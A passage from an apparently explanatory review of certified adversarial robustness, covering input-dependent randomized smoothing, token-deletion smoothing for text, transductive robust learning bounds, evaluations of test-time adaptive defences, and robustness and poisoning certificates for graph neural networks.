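A developer who wants the protection of σ = 0.5 and uses σ₁ = 1 for the first step must use σ₂ of about 0.58 for the second. The certificate holds at x + δ even though the mask may change there, because the composition rule covers that change. The method therefore passes the recomputation test without requiring a proof that anything is locally constant.

The mask reduces the noise needed when the attacker can change every pixel by a limited amount. Removing three quarters of the pixels halves the maximum ℓ2 length of such a perturbation, so half the noise gives the same protection. If the limit is instead on the total ℓ2 length, the attacker can put the whole perturbation into the remaining pixels, and the mask does not reduce the noise needed. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* criticises the method for not extending to the ℓ2 norm, and for dividing a fixed noise budget instead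 of choosing a budget for each input.

### Deletion rates for text

Gaussian noise is unsuitable for text, because text is a sequence of discrete tokens (words or parts of words) whose length can vary. Smoothing can instead delete tokens at random, classify the shortened copies and take a vote. The deletion rate has the same role as σ. Longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their tokens before the classifier fails, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the deletion rate depend on the length of the text.

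An attacker in this setting inserts, deletes or substitutes tokens, and the certified radius is a number of edits. Insertions and deletions change the text's length, so they also change the deletion rate. Huang and colleagues allow for this as Súkeník and colleagues do, by finding the worst possible base classifier. They derive a lower bound on the top class's share of the votes at an edited text from its share at the original, both texts' deletion rates and lengths, and the length of the longest sequence of tokens the texts have in common.

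Because the rate depends only on length, all texts that result from the same numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions have the same bound. For three edits, there are therefore only ten combinations to check, whereas checking every edited text separately would be impossible.

A mismatch between deletion rates also does much less harm than a mismatch in σ between images. If the system deletes 90% of a 200-token text, each copy keeps about 20 tokens, give or take four. A few edits change the text's length by a few tokens and the rate only slightly, so copies of the edited text have nearly the same distribution of lengths.

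On four language tasks, Huang and colleagues report certified regions whose median size was up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than with earlier methods, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The improvement is real but less dramatic than it sounds, because size means the number of texts in the region, which grows extremely fast with the radius. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 200-token text has about six million versions that differ by one substitution, so 30 orders of magnitude would correspond to roughly five more edits.

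### What it is worth to keep the attacker away from σ

All the certificates in this section cover attacks on the choice of noise, unlike the transductive certificates for fitted noise. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculates certificates for the same system with and without these attacks, so the two can be compared.

Their system uses a trained network, the selector, to choose a noise level for each image from a continuous range. To make the selector more stable, they run it on many noisy copies of the image and use the median of the levels it returns. A perturbation can still move this median, but if the added noise has level σ_m and the perturbation is shorter than D, the new median lies between the Φ(−D/σ_m) and Φ(D/σ_m) percentiles of the levels returned for noisy copies of the clean image. When D is half of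 σ_m, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

The result is a range of possible noise levels. A certificate is still possible if the classifier returns the same class at x for every constant σ in the range, always with a radius of at least R. The classifier then returns that class at x + δ whichever of these levels the selector picks there. The dimension limit does not apply because this argument uses the votes at every σ in the range instead of inferring them from the votes at σ₀.

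In practice, Hase and colleagues test only three noise levels, the lowest, the median and the highest. They take the smallest of the three radii, cap it at D, and set it to zero if any of the three predictions is wrong or abstains. Testing only three levels makes the certificates approximate. For one network, σ can vary from 0.16 to 0.24, and three levels across that range are much too far apart for a proof to cover the gaps, given the dimension limit on CIFAR-10.

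They compare two scenarios on CIFAR-10, with a small network of four convolutional layers:

- If the attacker can change the image that the classifier receives but not the one that the selector receives, the system has better certified accuracy than a constant σ. It even exceeds a curve that takes the best constant σ separately at each radius.
- If the attacker can change both, certified accuracy is close to that of a constant σ at small radii and can fall below it at larger ones. Restricting the selector to a narrower range of noise levels reduces the loss.

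In this experiment, individual noise levels therefore had an advantage over a constant one only when the attacker could not influence the selector. That is realistic only in special arrangements, such as the camera with a protected channel. The size of the gap between the two scenarios is harder to judge, because both curves take the best results over several settings and the certificate for the second scenario is a worst-case bound that may be too pessimistic.

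Attacks on the system indicate that part of the gap is a real weakness. Hase and colleagues ran two versions of a standard gradient-based attack. When the attack used only the classifier's gradients, individual noise levels gave better accuracy than a constant σ with suitable settings. When it also used the gradients of a selector without median smoothing, accuracy on the attacked images dropped sharply. Median smoothing reduced the drop, especially for larger perturbations, but slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. With median smoothing, the system still did better than a constant σ against the stronger attack, although its certificates could not guarantee that advantage.

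## Training or adapting a model on the test inputs

None of the certificates described so far covers a network whose weights the defender updates on a perturbed test batch. Learning theorists have proved limits on the share of perturbed test inputs that a learner gets wrong. Other researchers have built defences that update real networks on test inputs, but most of the early ones failed once attackers took the update into account.

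### A transductive learner and its error bound

The theoretical bounds depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For a class of classifiers that assign one of two labels, A or B, it is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that assign A to everything left of a threshold on a line and B to the rest have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but given two points, they can't label the left one B and the right one A. Classifiers that assign A inside an interval and B outside it have VC dimension 2. More flexible classes have a higher VC dimension and generally need more training data.

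Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, study a learner that receives n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled test inputs, all drawn independently from one distribution. Before the learner receives them, an attacker who knows the learner and all the data may move every input, including the training inputs, by up to a distance γ. The training labels stay correct. The learner then picks any classifier h from its class that meets two conditions:

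1. Within γ of each training input it received, h gives the correct label everywhere.
2. Within γ of each test input it received, h gives the same label everywhere.

Suppose some classifier in the class would make no mistakes even if every input could move by 2γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, h misclassifies at most a share

(d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n

of the perturbed test inputs, where d is the VC dimension. The bound is linear in d. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, it is about 1.5%.

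The proof first reduces the problem to counting mistakes on clean data. Each clean test input lies within γ of the perturbed version that the learner received, so by condition 2, h gives both the same label. Any mistake on a perturbed input is therefore also a mistake on the clean one.

The rest is a standard counting argument. The training and test inputs together are 2n independent draws, so their division into two halves is random. If h makes s mistakes on the 2n clean inputs, all of them must lie in the test half, because condition 1 rules out mistakes on the training half. For any one labelling, the probability that a random division puts all s mistakes in the test half is at most 2⁻ˢ. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most about (2n)ᵈ labellings of 2n points, so the probability that any of them makes no mistakes on the training half and s on the test half is at most about (2n)ᵈ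 · 2⁻ˢ.

### The stricter benchmark

The 2γ assumption is a serious restriction. An attacker can move an input by γ, and condition 2 then requires h to be constant within another γ of the new position. A classifier is guaranteed to meet the conditions only if it is correct within 2γ of the clean inputs.

For example, suppose γ = 1, all class A inputs lie at 0, and all class B inputs lie at 3, with equal numbers in each class. A threshold of 1.5 classifies every perturbed input correctly, because the attacker can raise class A inputs only to 1 and lower class B inputs only to 2. If the attacker moves the test inputs from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 2, Condition 2 rules out every threshold between 0 and 2 and every threshold between 1 and 3. A threshold must lie between 0 and 3 to fit the training data, so the learner has no classifier to choose, even though 1.5 would make no errors.

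When no classifier in the class is perfect at radius 2γ, Montasser and colleagues also bound the error by twice the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves at that radius, plus a term proportional to √(d/n). In the example, every threshold fails on at least half the inputs at radius 2, so the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing. An ordinary benchmark would use radius 1, where the lowest error is zero.

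If class B lay at 5 instead of 3, any threshold between 2 and 3 would meet the learner's requirement. The classes must therefore be about 4γ apart, whereas the ordinary benchmark needs only 2γ. Risse and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels were 3.61 apart. A perfect classifier is then possible only for γ up to about 0.9 under the stricter benchmark, compared with 1.8 under the ordinary one.

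### How the exponential gap closed

When Montasser and colleagues published their bound, it looked like strong evidence for transduction. The best inductive result, which the same three researchers had proved in 2019, used the ordinary benchmark but needed far more data. Its sample size grew with the VC dimension multiplied by the dual VC dimension, which is the largest number of classifiers whose answers can form every possible pattern as the input varies. For a VC dimension of d, the dual can be as high as 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1, or 2,047 when d = 10.

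Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, closed the gap by proving an inductive bound proportional to d/n against the ordinary benchmark, for cases where a perfect robust classifier exists. His learner draws many random samples from the training set, fits a classifier to each and takes a majority vote. Each fit minimises the number of training inputs that the classifier gets wrong under some allowed perturbation. Adversarial training approximates such a fit in practice.

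Voting helps because the separate classifiers can fail at different perturbations. Suppose an image has 100 allowed perturbations and each classifier errs on one of them, chosen at random. An attacker can fool any single classifier, so each has a robust error of 100% on this image. But the vote is wrong only if at least half the classifiers err on the same perturbation, which almost never happens. The 2019 work had already shown that a learner restricted to a single classifier from the class can fail even at VC dimension 1.

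Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently reached the same rate with a slightly different vote in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They keep each training example with probability one half, fit a robust classifier to the examples kept, and combine the classifiers from all possible subsets. To prove the rate, they remove one training example at a time and count the examples on which the vote built from the remaining data fails.

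If the vote fails at some perturbation of a removed example, at least half the classifiers trained without that example fail there. A classifier trained with the example cannot fail there, because it fits the example under every allowed perturbation. A classifier that fails at such perturbations of r examples must therefore come from a subset that omits all r, and only a fraction 2⁻ʳ of the subsets do. Since a class of VC dimension d can produce relatively few patterns of errors, large values of r cannot be common. At most 60d examples therefore fail, regardless of the size of the training set or the perturbations the attacker may use.

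With d = 10 and 10,000 training examples, this gives an expected robust error of at most about 6%, while the 2021 transductive bound gives about 1.5%. The factor of 60 comes from a short proof and is probably far from the best possible. Still, a bound that is linear in the VC dimension is not necessarily smaller than another bound at practical sample sizes.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also show that when no classifier is perfect, the learner's error exceeds that of the best robust classifier by at most an amount of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). This matches the best possible rate for ordinary learning without an attacker. In the worst case, robust learning therefore needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors.

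These inductive results also apply to transductive problems because, as Montasser and colleagues point out, one can fit an inductive learner's classifier to the training data and then apply it to the test batch. With clean training data, the 2026 learners therefore achieve a rate linear in d for a test batch without the stricter benchmark.

The reverse conversion, from a transductive learner to an inductive one, does not work for their learner. In ordinary learning, a developer can make this conversion by placing a new input among held-back training inputs that fill out a test batch. Without an adversary the two settings are close, and *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (2026) notes that transductive bounds should approach inductive ones as the test set grows. With an adversary, only the new input is perturbed and the held-back ones are clean, so the attacker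 can concentrate on that one input. In a real test batch, the attacker must find perturbations that cause many mistakes at once.

The 2021 learner still has the advantages of tolerating perturbed training inputs and outputting one classifier from the class instead of a vote. A vote can require many robust fits, as Montasser shows with a matching lower bound. For some classes, any learner that makes fewer robust fits than the dual VC dimension can have an error above 20% with probability at least one third, no matter how much training data it has. For many natural classes, however, the dual VC dimension is no larger than the VC dimension or only polynomially larger.

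Unlabelled data can also help when they are not the test inputs. According to *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), if a learner has extra clean, unlabelled inputs from the same distribution and a perfect robust classifier exists, the number of labels needed depends on a quantity that can be much smaller than the VC dimension. That quantity cannot bound the number of labels when no such classifier exists. A developer can collect the unlabelled inputs and finish training the classifier before deployment, so the setting remains inductive.

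### An average over the test set is not a certificate

The transductive bound limits the number of mistakes on the test set but does not identify which inputs are misclassified. In the example with 10,000 test inputs, it allows about 150 mistakes, and the attacker can influence where they occur. A certificate applies to a specific input, but it proves only that the prediction stays the same around that input, not that it is correct. The bound also assumes that the clean training and test inputs come from the same distribution, while a smoothing certificate does not require this assumption.

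A low average error does not guarantee that any particular prediction is stable. Let γ = 1 again, with training inputs at 0 (class A) and 10 (class B) and a test input at 5. Condition 2 rules out thresholds between 4 and 6 but allows both 3 and 7, which give the test input different classes. The learner may choose either, depending on the rest of the batch or the input's exact position. It can therefore fail the recomputation test at this input and still satisfy the bound, because the bound allows a few mistakes. Adaptive Randomized Smoothing certifies single predictions through test-time adaptation, but it adapts a mask and does not change the weights.

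For large neural networks the bound is usually too loose to be informative. If a network is flexible enough to fit every possible labelling of its n training images, its VC dimension is at least n, and the bound exceeds 100%. The theory may still lead to useful algorithms. Montasser and colleagues propose training the network to be correct around each labelled input and constant around each unlabelled test input, which developers can approximate with adversarial training on both sets.

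### Arbitrary test inputs and the option to abstain

Limits on perturbation size are a modelling choice that an attacker may ignore. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker submit any test inputs. No learner can label all such inputs reliably. For example, if the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, the training data may be consistent with either label for a test input of 50.

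Their learner may therefore abstain. It receives the labelled training data and the unlabelled test inputs, and decides which test inputs to answer. Two rates measure its performance: the share of test inputs that it answers wrongly, and the share of clean inputs from the training distribution that it rejects. Both are necessary because a learner that rejects everything never gives a wrong answer.

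Goldwasser and colleagues prove that both rates can be low for any class of bounded VC dimension, even if the attacker knows the whole algorithm and has unlimited computing power. Before their work, no such guarantee existed even for intervals on a line. However, their error bound shrinks more slowly with added data than the transductive bound with limited perturbations. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists the error as of order √(d log n / n) when a perfect classifier exists, so halving it takes roughly four times as much data, rather than about twice as much.

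Palumbo and colleagues again limit perturbations to at most γ but still allow the classifier to reject inputs. They use a rule from Florian Tramèr that turns any classifier h into one that can reject. The new classifier rejects an input if h's output changes anywhere within γ/3 of that input, and otherwise returns h's output.

Let x be a clean test input, z the version the system receives, and q the point one third of the way from x to z. Suppose h gives the correct label everywhere within γ/3 of q. Since z is at most 2γ/3 from q, the balls of radius γ/3 around q and z share a point, and h is correct there. If h is constant on the ball around z, its answer at z is therefore also correct. If h is not constant on that ball, the system rejects z, which does not count as an error because z is perturbed. If the input is unperturbed, then x = q = z, so the system accepts it and answers correctly.

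The point q is at most γ/3 from x, so this argument only needs the classifier to be perfect within 2γ/3 of the clean inputs, one third of the distance the 2021 bound requires. The error bound has the same form as before. In principle, if transduction alone can tolerate perturbations of length 1 on some data, the combination could tolerate perturbations of length 3 on the same data.

The learner receives z but does not know q, so to be safe it must make h constant around every possible q, which again means everywhere within γ of z. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the learner may then find no classifier, and they guarantee that it finds one only under the old 2γ condition. In the example with classes at 0 and 3, the threshold 1.5 meets the weaker benchmark, but the learner still has no classifier it can choose. The weaker benchmark therefore describes how good a classifier is if the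 learner finds one, and Palumbo and colleagues offer it mainly as guidance for a practical defence.

### Who moves last

In the inductive setting, the defender fixes the network and the attacker moves last. Defences that update at test time reverse this order. The table shows the order of moves in the main settings.

| Setting | First move | Last move |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive | Defender fixes the classifier | Attacker perturbs the inputs |
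| Adapted to clean inputs, then frozen | Defender fits the classifier to the clean batch | Attacker perturbs the inputs |
| Transductive robust learning | Attacker perturbs the batch, knowing the learner | Defender fits a classifier to the perturbed batch |
| Evaluation on a frozen copy | Attacker perturbs the batch to fool the old network | Defender updates the network |

When a defender adapts its network to the test inputs, the attacker should look for a batch U′ that fools F(U′), the network adapted to U′. An attack on a frozen copy instead looks for a batch that fools the old network F. The attacker can submit that batch to the real system, but it is rarely the most harmful one. The system's accuracy on it is therefore never lower than its accuracy under the worst attack, and can be much higher.

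In the earlier example, where the defender draws the boundary in the widest gap on a line, an evaluator who attacked a frozen copy of the model would report perfect robustness to shifts of up to 2. But a shift of 1.5 changes the answer once the defender redraws the boundary.

Moving last gives the defender little protection if the update is deterministic, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can simulate it on any candidate batch. Chen and colleagues therefore pay particular attention to private randomness, such as random starting weights that the defender draws after the attack. The attacker can simulate the update with other random draws, but cannot reproduce the network that the defender will use.

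When a defence processes several batches, the defender may carry the updated network from one batch to the next, and an attacker who obtains it can prepare a better attack on the following batch. An attacker may also collect many inputs and choose the order in which to submit them. Chen and colleagues mostly evaluate the setting that favours the defender, in which batches arrive in their natural order and the attacker never obtains the defender's intermediate networks.

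### What happened when attacks took the update into account

Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of defence that adapt a network to unlabelled test inputs, along with a fourth that retrains it for each batch:

- Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) takes one test input at a time and fine-tunes the network on the most similar examples from a training set that includes adversarial ones.
- Defensive entropy minimisation (DENT) adjusts a small set of scaling parameters in the network so that its predictions on the test inputs become more confident.
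- A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) learns from labelled training images and unlabelled test images together. Researchers developed the technique for data whose training and test images come from different sources, and Chen and colleagues tried it as a defence.
- Transductive adversarial training (TADV) repeats adversarial training from scratch, with fresh randomness, whenever a new test batch arrives.

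The attack alternates between simulating the defender's update on the current perturbed batch and looking for perturbations that fool the networks from all the simulated updates so far. Perturbations that fool many related networks are more likely to fool the one the defender finally produces.

The table shows accuracy on attacked images. The third column is the accuracy of the base network, without any update, under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for fixed networks. The fourth is the accuracy of the updated network on perturbations that AutoAttack computed for a fixed network. The last column is the lowest accuracy under any attack tried. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and an attacker could change each one by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

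| Defence | Dataset | Base network | Updated, frozen-copy attack | Updated, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary base | MNIST | 0% | 97.7% | 0.5% |
| RMC, ordinary base | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained base | MNIST | 87.7% | 95.7% | 58.8% |
| RMC, adversarially trained base | CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, one of seven bases | CIFAR-10 | 57.3% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
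| DANN | MNIST | 0% | 97.6% | 6.2% |
| DANN | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| TADV | MNIST | 86.6% | 96.1% | 94.3% |
| TADV | CIFAR-10 | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

RMC with an ordinary base network appeared almost invulnerable but turned out to have almost no robustness. With an adversarially trained base network, it did worse than that network alone, possibly because the attacker's perturbation affects which training examples RMC selects, giving the attacker some control over the update.

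The result for DANN shows why attackers need to consider several simulated networks. DANN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.0% when the attack targeted only the most recent network and 5.5% when it targeted all of them.

DENT's earlier reputation came from tests that ran AutoAttack directly on the updating network. For the base network in the table, this gave a robust accuracy of 80.1%, an apparent gain of almost 23 percentage points. Under the strongest attack, the gain was only 1.1 points, and it was at most 2.4 points on any of the seven base networks. An attack on a frozen copy was nearly sufficient if it was designed to produce confident mistakes, which makes sense because DENT increases the network's confidence in whatever it already predicts. Chen and colleagues report that they could break DENT completely when the order was chosen adversarially.

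Transductive adversarial training is the exception. Its accuracy fell under stronger attacks but stayed about eight points above the base network on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10. To attack it, Chen and colleagues trained ten networks with independent randomness and looked for perturbations that fooled all ten, but these perturbations often failed against the defender's new network. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement over the base network to randomness drawn after the attack. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the test inputs carry useful information, and a stronger attack might reduce it further.

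Chen and colleagues also tested URejectron, a version of Goldwasser and colleagues' abstaining learner, on photographs of traffic signs. It worked as intended against one common attack. Under another attack, adversarial images very similar to clean ones passed its filter and caused many errors. It also rejected every image in a set with harmless changes, such as slight brightening. The theoretical guarantee assumes a hypothesis class of bounded VC dimension and enough data for that class, an assumption that deep networks at this scale do not usefully meet.

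*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined a wider range of image classifiers that optimise something at test time. None of the defences was significantly more robust than a static network. Some weakened the network they were meant to protect, while increasing the computation needed for each prediction. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising and recommend specific steps for testing it. Both evaluations concern defences from around 2020 to 2022, so they give reason to distrust frozen-copy results but do not show how well later designs work.

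In 2024, Palumbo and colleagues built a defence from their theory. It adversarially trains a model on the labelled data and the test batch together, then rejects any input for which a short search finds a nearby input that the model classifies differently. They tested it against a version of Chen and colleagues' attack, modified to avoid rejection as well. On CIFAR-10, with a small network, the defence scored 73.9%, compared with 54.1% for transductive adversarial training and 63.4% for adversarial training with rejection alone.

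Both parts of the attack were necessary. The defence scored 85.3% when the attack simulated the update but ignored the rejection rule. AutoAttack on a separately trained copy gave 75.6%, so in this case the frozen copy overstated robustness by less than two points.

These scores count a rejection as a success if the attacker has perturbed the input at all. With a larger network, the defence scored 81.6% on CIFAR-10, against 71.1% for the best inductive network compared, which must answer every input. But the defence rejected 11.1% of the inputs, so it may have answered as few as 70.5% correctly. On CIFAR-100, it scored 57.9% against 42.7%, with 17.1% rejected, so it answered at least 40.8% correctly. The advantage is real if a rejection is harmless, for example because a person can check the image, but most or all of it may disappear if the system must act on every input.

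The defence also requires the developer to retrain the network for every batch, and each retraining takes up to twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. Palumbo and colleagues recommend the defence for applications that can wait for batches about as large as the training set.

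## Graphs whose test nodes are present during training

Developers can choose whether to train on the test inputs when working with images, but doing so is standard practice on many graph problems because the training data and test inputs belong to the same graph.

### Node classification

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a citation network, each node is a scientific paper, an edge joins two papers if one cites the other, and each paper has features, such as a list of the words it contains. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) defines node classification as predicting the classes of most nodes in one large graph from the known classes of a few. Cora-ML, a common benchmark, has 2,810 papers on seven topics. Researchers typically train on 20 labeled papers per topic, or 140 in all, about 5%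 of the papers.

A graph neural network predicts a node's class from its features and those of its neighbours. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the most common design, each layer takes a weighted average of a node's values and its neighbours' values, then transforms the result with trained weights. After two such layers, a prediction depends on all nodes within two steps. Test nodes that are in the graph during training can therefore affect the trained weights, because their features contribute to the predictions for nearby labelled nodes, even though their own labels are not used.

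In the inductive version, the developer trains on a graph without the test nodes, then adds them with their edges. For example, a library's problem is inductive if it trains a model on this year's papers to classify next year's, and transductive if it is filling in missing topics in a finished catalogue.

The attacks also differ from those on images. An attacker adds or deletes edges, or changes node features, and the size of the attack is usually the number of these changes. A change at one node can alter the predictions for its neighbours.

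### How a model can memorise the graph

Most research on robust graph networks assumes that an attacker changes the graph after training. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that this assumption makes the transductive problem trivial. The developer has the clean graph during training, so the system can store it and classify the stored copy instead of any graph that arrives later. Its accuracy under attack then equals its accuracy on clean data, for any network and any number of changed edges.

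A five-node graph with edges 1–2, 1–3, 3–4 and 4–5 illustrates this. Node 1 has label A, node 5 has label B, and the other three are test nodes. The classifier gives each test node the label of the nearest labeled node, so nodes 2 and 3 get A and node 4 gets B. Suppose all three answers are correct.

If an attacker deletes the edge 1–3, node 3 can reach only node 5, and its answer changes to B. This one deletion reduces accuracy from 100% to 67%. A second system stores the three original answers and returns them regardless of the edges. It still scores 100% even if the attacker deletes all four edges.

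Suppose node 6 arrives, joined only to node 4, and its true class is B. It is two steps from node 5 and three from node 1, so the original rule gives the correct answer. The second system has no stored answer for node 6, so it must apply the rule. It could first restore the old edges from storage, but it has no clean record of the new node's edges. An attacker who adds the edge 6–1 puts node 6 one step from label A and changes the answer from B to A.

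The stored answers satisfy guarantee (2), which covers changes made after the system is final. But they fail the recomputation test, because a system that rebuilds its store from the altered graph stores the wrong answer for node 3. Their good score gives no information about the network, as with the balls of constant radius in Súkeník and colleagues' thought experiment.

Gosch and colleagues also prove that the memorising system is an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem of minimising the error under the worst allowed change. The attacker may leave the graph unchanged, so no model's error under attack can be below its error on the clean graph. A memorising system has the same error in both cases, so if it starts from the most accurate model on the clean graph, no other model of that type can have a lower error under attack.

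A finished catalogue needs only a stored list of answers, so it does not need a robust network. Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to later changes is most relevant when the data can also change naturally. A system must then respond to natural changes while resisting malicious ones, but a stored list gives the same answers after either.

### Self-training and the earlier results

A trained network can memorise answers without storing them explicitly. Many earlier defences used self-training, in which a first network learns from the labelled nodes and predicts labels, called pseudo-labels, for all the other nodes on the clean graph. A second network then trains on every node, using pseudo-labels where true labels are missing. In the transductive setting, these nodes include the test nodes, so the second network has trained on a clean-graph pseudo-label for every test node.

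Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on the Cora citation network in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could even reduce robustness. They found the same pattern with other networks, a second dataset and a weaker training attack. The gains from an influential 2019 defence, which had been attributed to adversarial training, were therefore mostly due to pseudo-labels for the test nodes.

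They then came close to perfect robustness in practice with GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance. They trained it with pseudo-labels against attacks that could change as many edges as the graph contained. On Cora, it classified 82.0% of the clean test nodes correctly. With 100% of the edges perturbed, its accuracy was between 80.6% and 81.7%, depending on the attack. On Citeseer, another citation network, its lowest accuracy under attack was 71.0%, compared with 71.8% without an attack.

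The network achieved this by largely ignoring the edges and memorising which pseudo-label went with which features. This worked because the attacker changed only edges, so each test node had the same features as in training. An attacker who could also change features would probably have done more damage.

Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for graph networks, all of which used the transductive setting. None of the evaluations in those papers could rule out memorisation as the source of every gain, although the setting alone does not prove that it was.

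### Results on new nodes

For a fair test, Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them only for evaluation. Self-training could then use only the remaining unlabelled nodes, so it could not reveal answers for the test nodes. Gosch and colleagues also limited the changes at each node to half its number of edges. Without such a limit, a budget of 5% on Cora-ML allows 798 edge changes. Nodes in that graph have fewer than six edges on average, so an attacker can replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes.

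The table shows accuracy on new nodes under this attack, with a total budget of 25% of the test nodes' edges.

| Network and training | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 47.9% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 61.7% | 57.0% | 50.8% |
| GPRGNN, self-training | 67.6% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training | 70.0% | 74.4% | 70.1% |

Adversarial training now clearly helps on Cora-ML and Citeseer, but on Cora it adds only 2.4 points, about as much as the standard error over three random splits. Self-training still helps, which suggests that it does more than leak test answers. Clean accuracy was slightly higher for the last network in the table than for the ordinary GCN on all three datasets, so the gains did not require sacrificing it.

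Robustness on new nodes is still limited. Under an attack with no limit per node, again with a budget of 25% of the edges, the memorising network's accuracy on Cora fell from 82.0% to 81.6%, while that of an adversarially trained GPRGNN tested on new nodes fell from 79.9% to 66.3%. The memorising network had trained against a larger budget, but memorisation probably explains most of the difference.

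The improvement also appears in certificates. Randomized smoothing works on graphs if the noise consists of random edge changes. Here, the noise removed each existing edge with probability 0.6 and added each missing edge with probability 0.01. On Citeseer, the smoothed ordinary GCN had a certified accuracy of 1.7% against three added edges, compared with 69.1% for GPRGNN after self-training and adversarial training. Part of this gap arises because the ordinary GCN tolerates the noise badly; smoothing alone cut its accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3%. The failure probability was 5%, fifty times the value that Cohen and colleagues used for images. These certificates are inductive because the developers fixed the weights and the noise before the test nodes arrived.

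### When the graph changes before training

An evasion attack happens after training, while a poisoning attack changes the training data. When the data are separate images, the two attacks usually alter different files. In a transductive graph, altering the same edge can be either kind of attack, depending on whether it happens before or after training. Gosch and colleagues remark that evasion on such a graph is strictly speaking an inductive problem, in which the attacker's change is the only one between training and testing.

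Suppose someone deletes the edge 1–3 before the memorising system stores its answers. The system then records the wrong answer, B, for node 3, and because it is perfectly robust, it keeps returning B even if someone later restores the edge.

In a citation or social network, an attacker can often act at any time, for example by creating false links before training. A certificate for fixed weights does not cover this case, because training on an altered graph produces different weights.

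Training accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a network can fit a badly corrupted graph as well as a clean one. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022), a small GCN reached nearly 100% training accuracy on Cora even when all the labels were random.

### Certificates for a trained network

Zügner and Günnemann certify the prediction of a GCN that has finished training. The edges stay fixed, and the attacker may change up to Q binary features in total and up to q at any one node. For the predicted class y* and another class y, the certificate depends on the smallest margin that the attacker can achieve:

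m(y*, y) = the minimum of f(X′)_y* − f(X′)_y over all allowed feature tables X′,

where f gives the network's score for each class at the node in question. If this margin is positive for every other class, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

Finding the exact minimum is usually infeasible, so the method computes a lower bound in three steps:

1. It keeps only the part of the graph close enough to influence the node.
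2. It lets each feature take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only those two.
3. It replaces each ReLU, the network's step that turns negative numbers into zero, with a set of linear limits. If the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, for instance, an input of 0 may produce any output from 0 to 0.5, although the true output is 0.

The result is a linear program, which is efficient to solve. The relaxed problem includes every real attack, so a positive minimum proves robustness. If the minimum is negative, the solution may give a real attack, because the optimal features in the relaxed problem are all zeros and ones. Running the network on these features shows whether its prediction changes. If it does not, the node's status remains unknown.

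Other certificates for fixed weights cover different changes or give different bounds. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) certifies predictions against changes to the edges. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) uses abstract interpretation, which tracks sets of possible values through the network.

Zügner and Günnemann also trained their network to be robust around the unlabelled nodes, which in some cases raised robustness fourfold. In a transductive benchmark those nodes include the test nodes, so the certificate has the form of guarantee (2).

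### Certificates that include training

To cover changes before training, a proof must bound the effect of every allowed change on the weights and then on the prediction. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) do this for changes to node features in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. Their method, QPCert, uses a known result about very wide networks. As the width grows, training with a certain loss gives the same classifier as a support vector machine whose kernel, a measure of similarity between nodes, comes from the network's design. The prediction for a test node t is the sign of

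Σ yᵢ αᵢ Q_ti,

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes, yᵢ is the label +1 or −1, Q_ti is the similarity between t and node i, and αᵢ is the influence that training gives to node i.

The attacker's changes affect both the similarities and the influences. QPCert first computes an interval for each similarity that contains its value under every allowed change. It must then account for all the influences that training could produce from similarities within these intervals. Because training is an optimisation problem, QPCert replaces it with the conditions that any optimal solution must meet. This combines the attacker's problem and the training into a single mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. If the sum keeps its sign at the program's optimum, retraining on any allowed version of the graph gives the same prediction.

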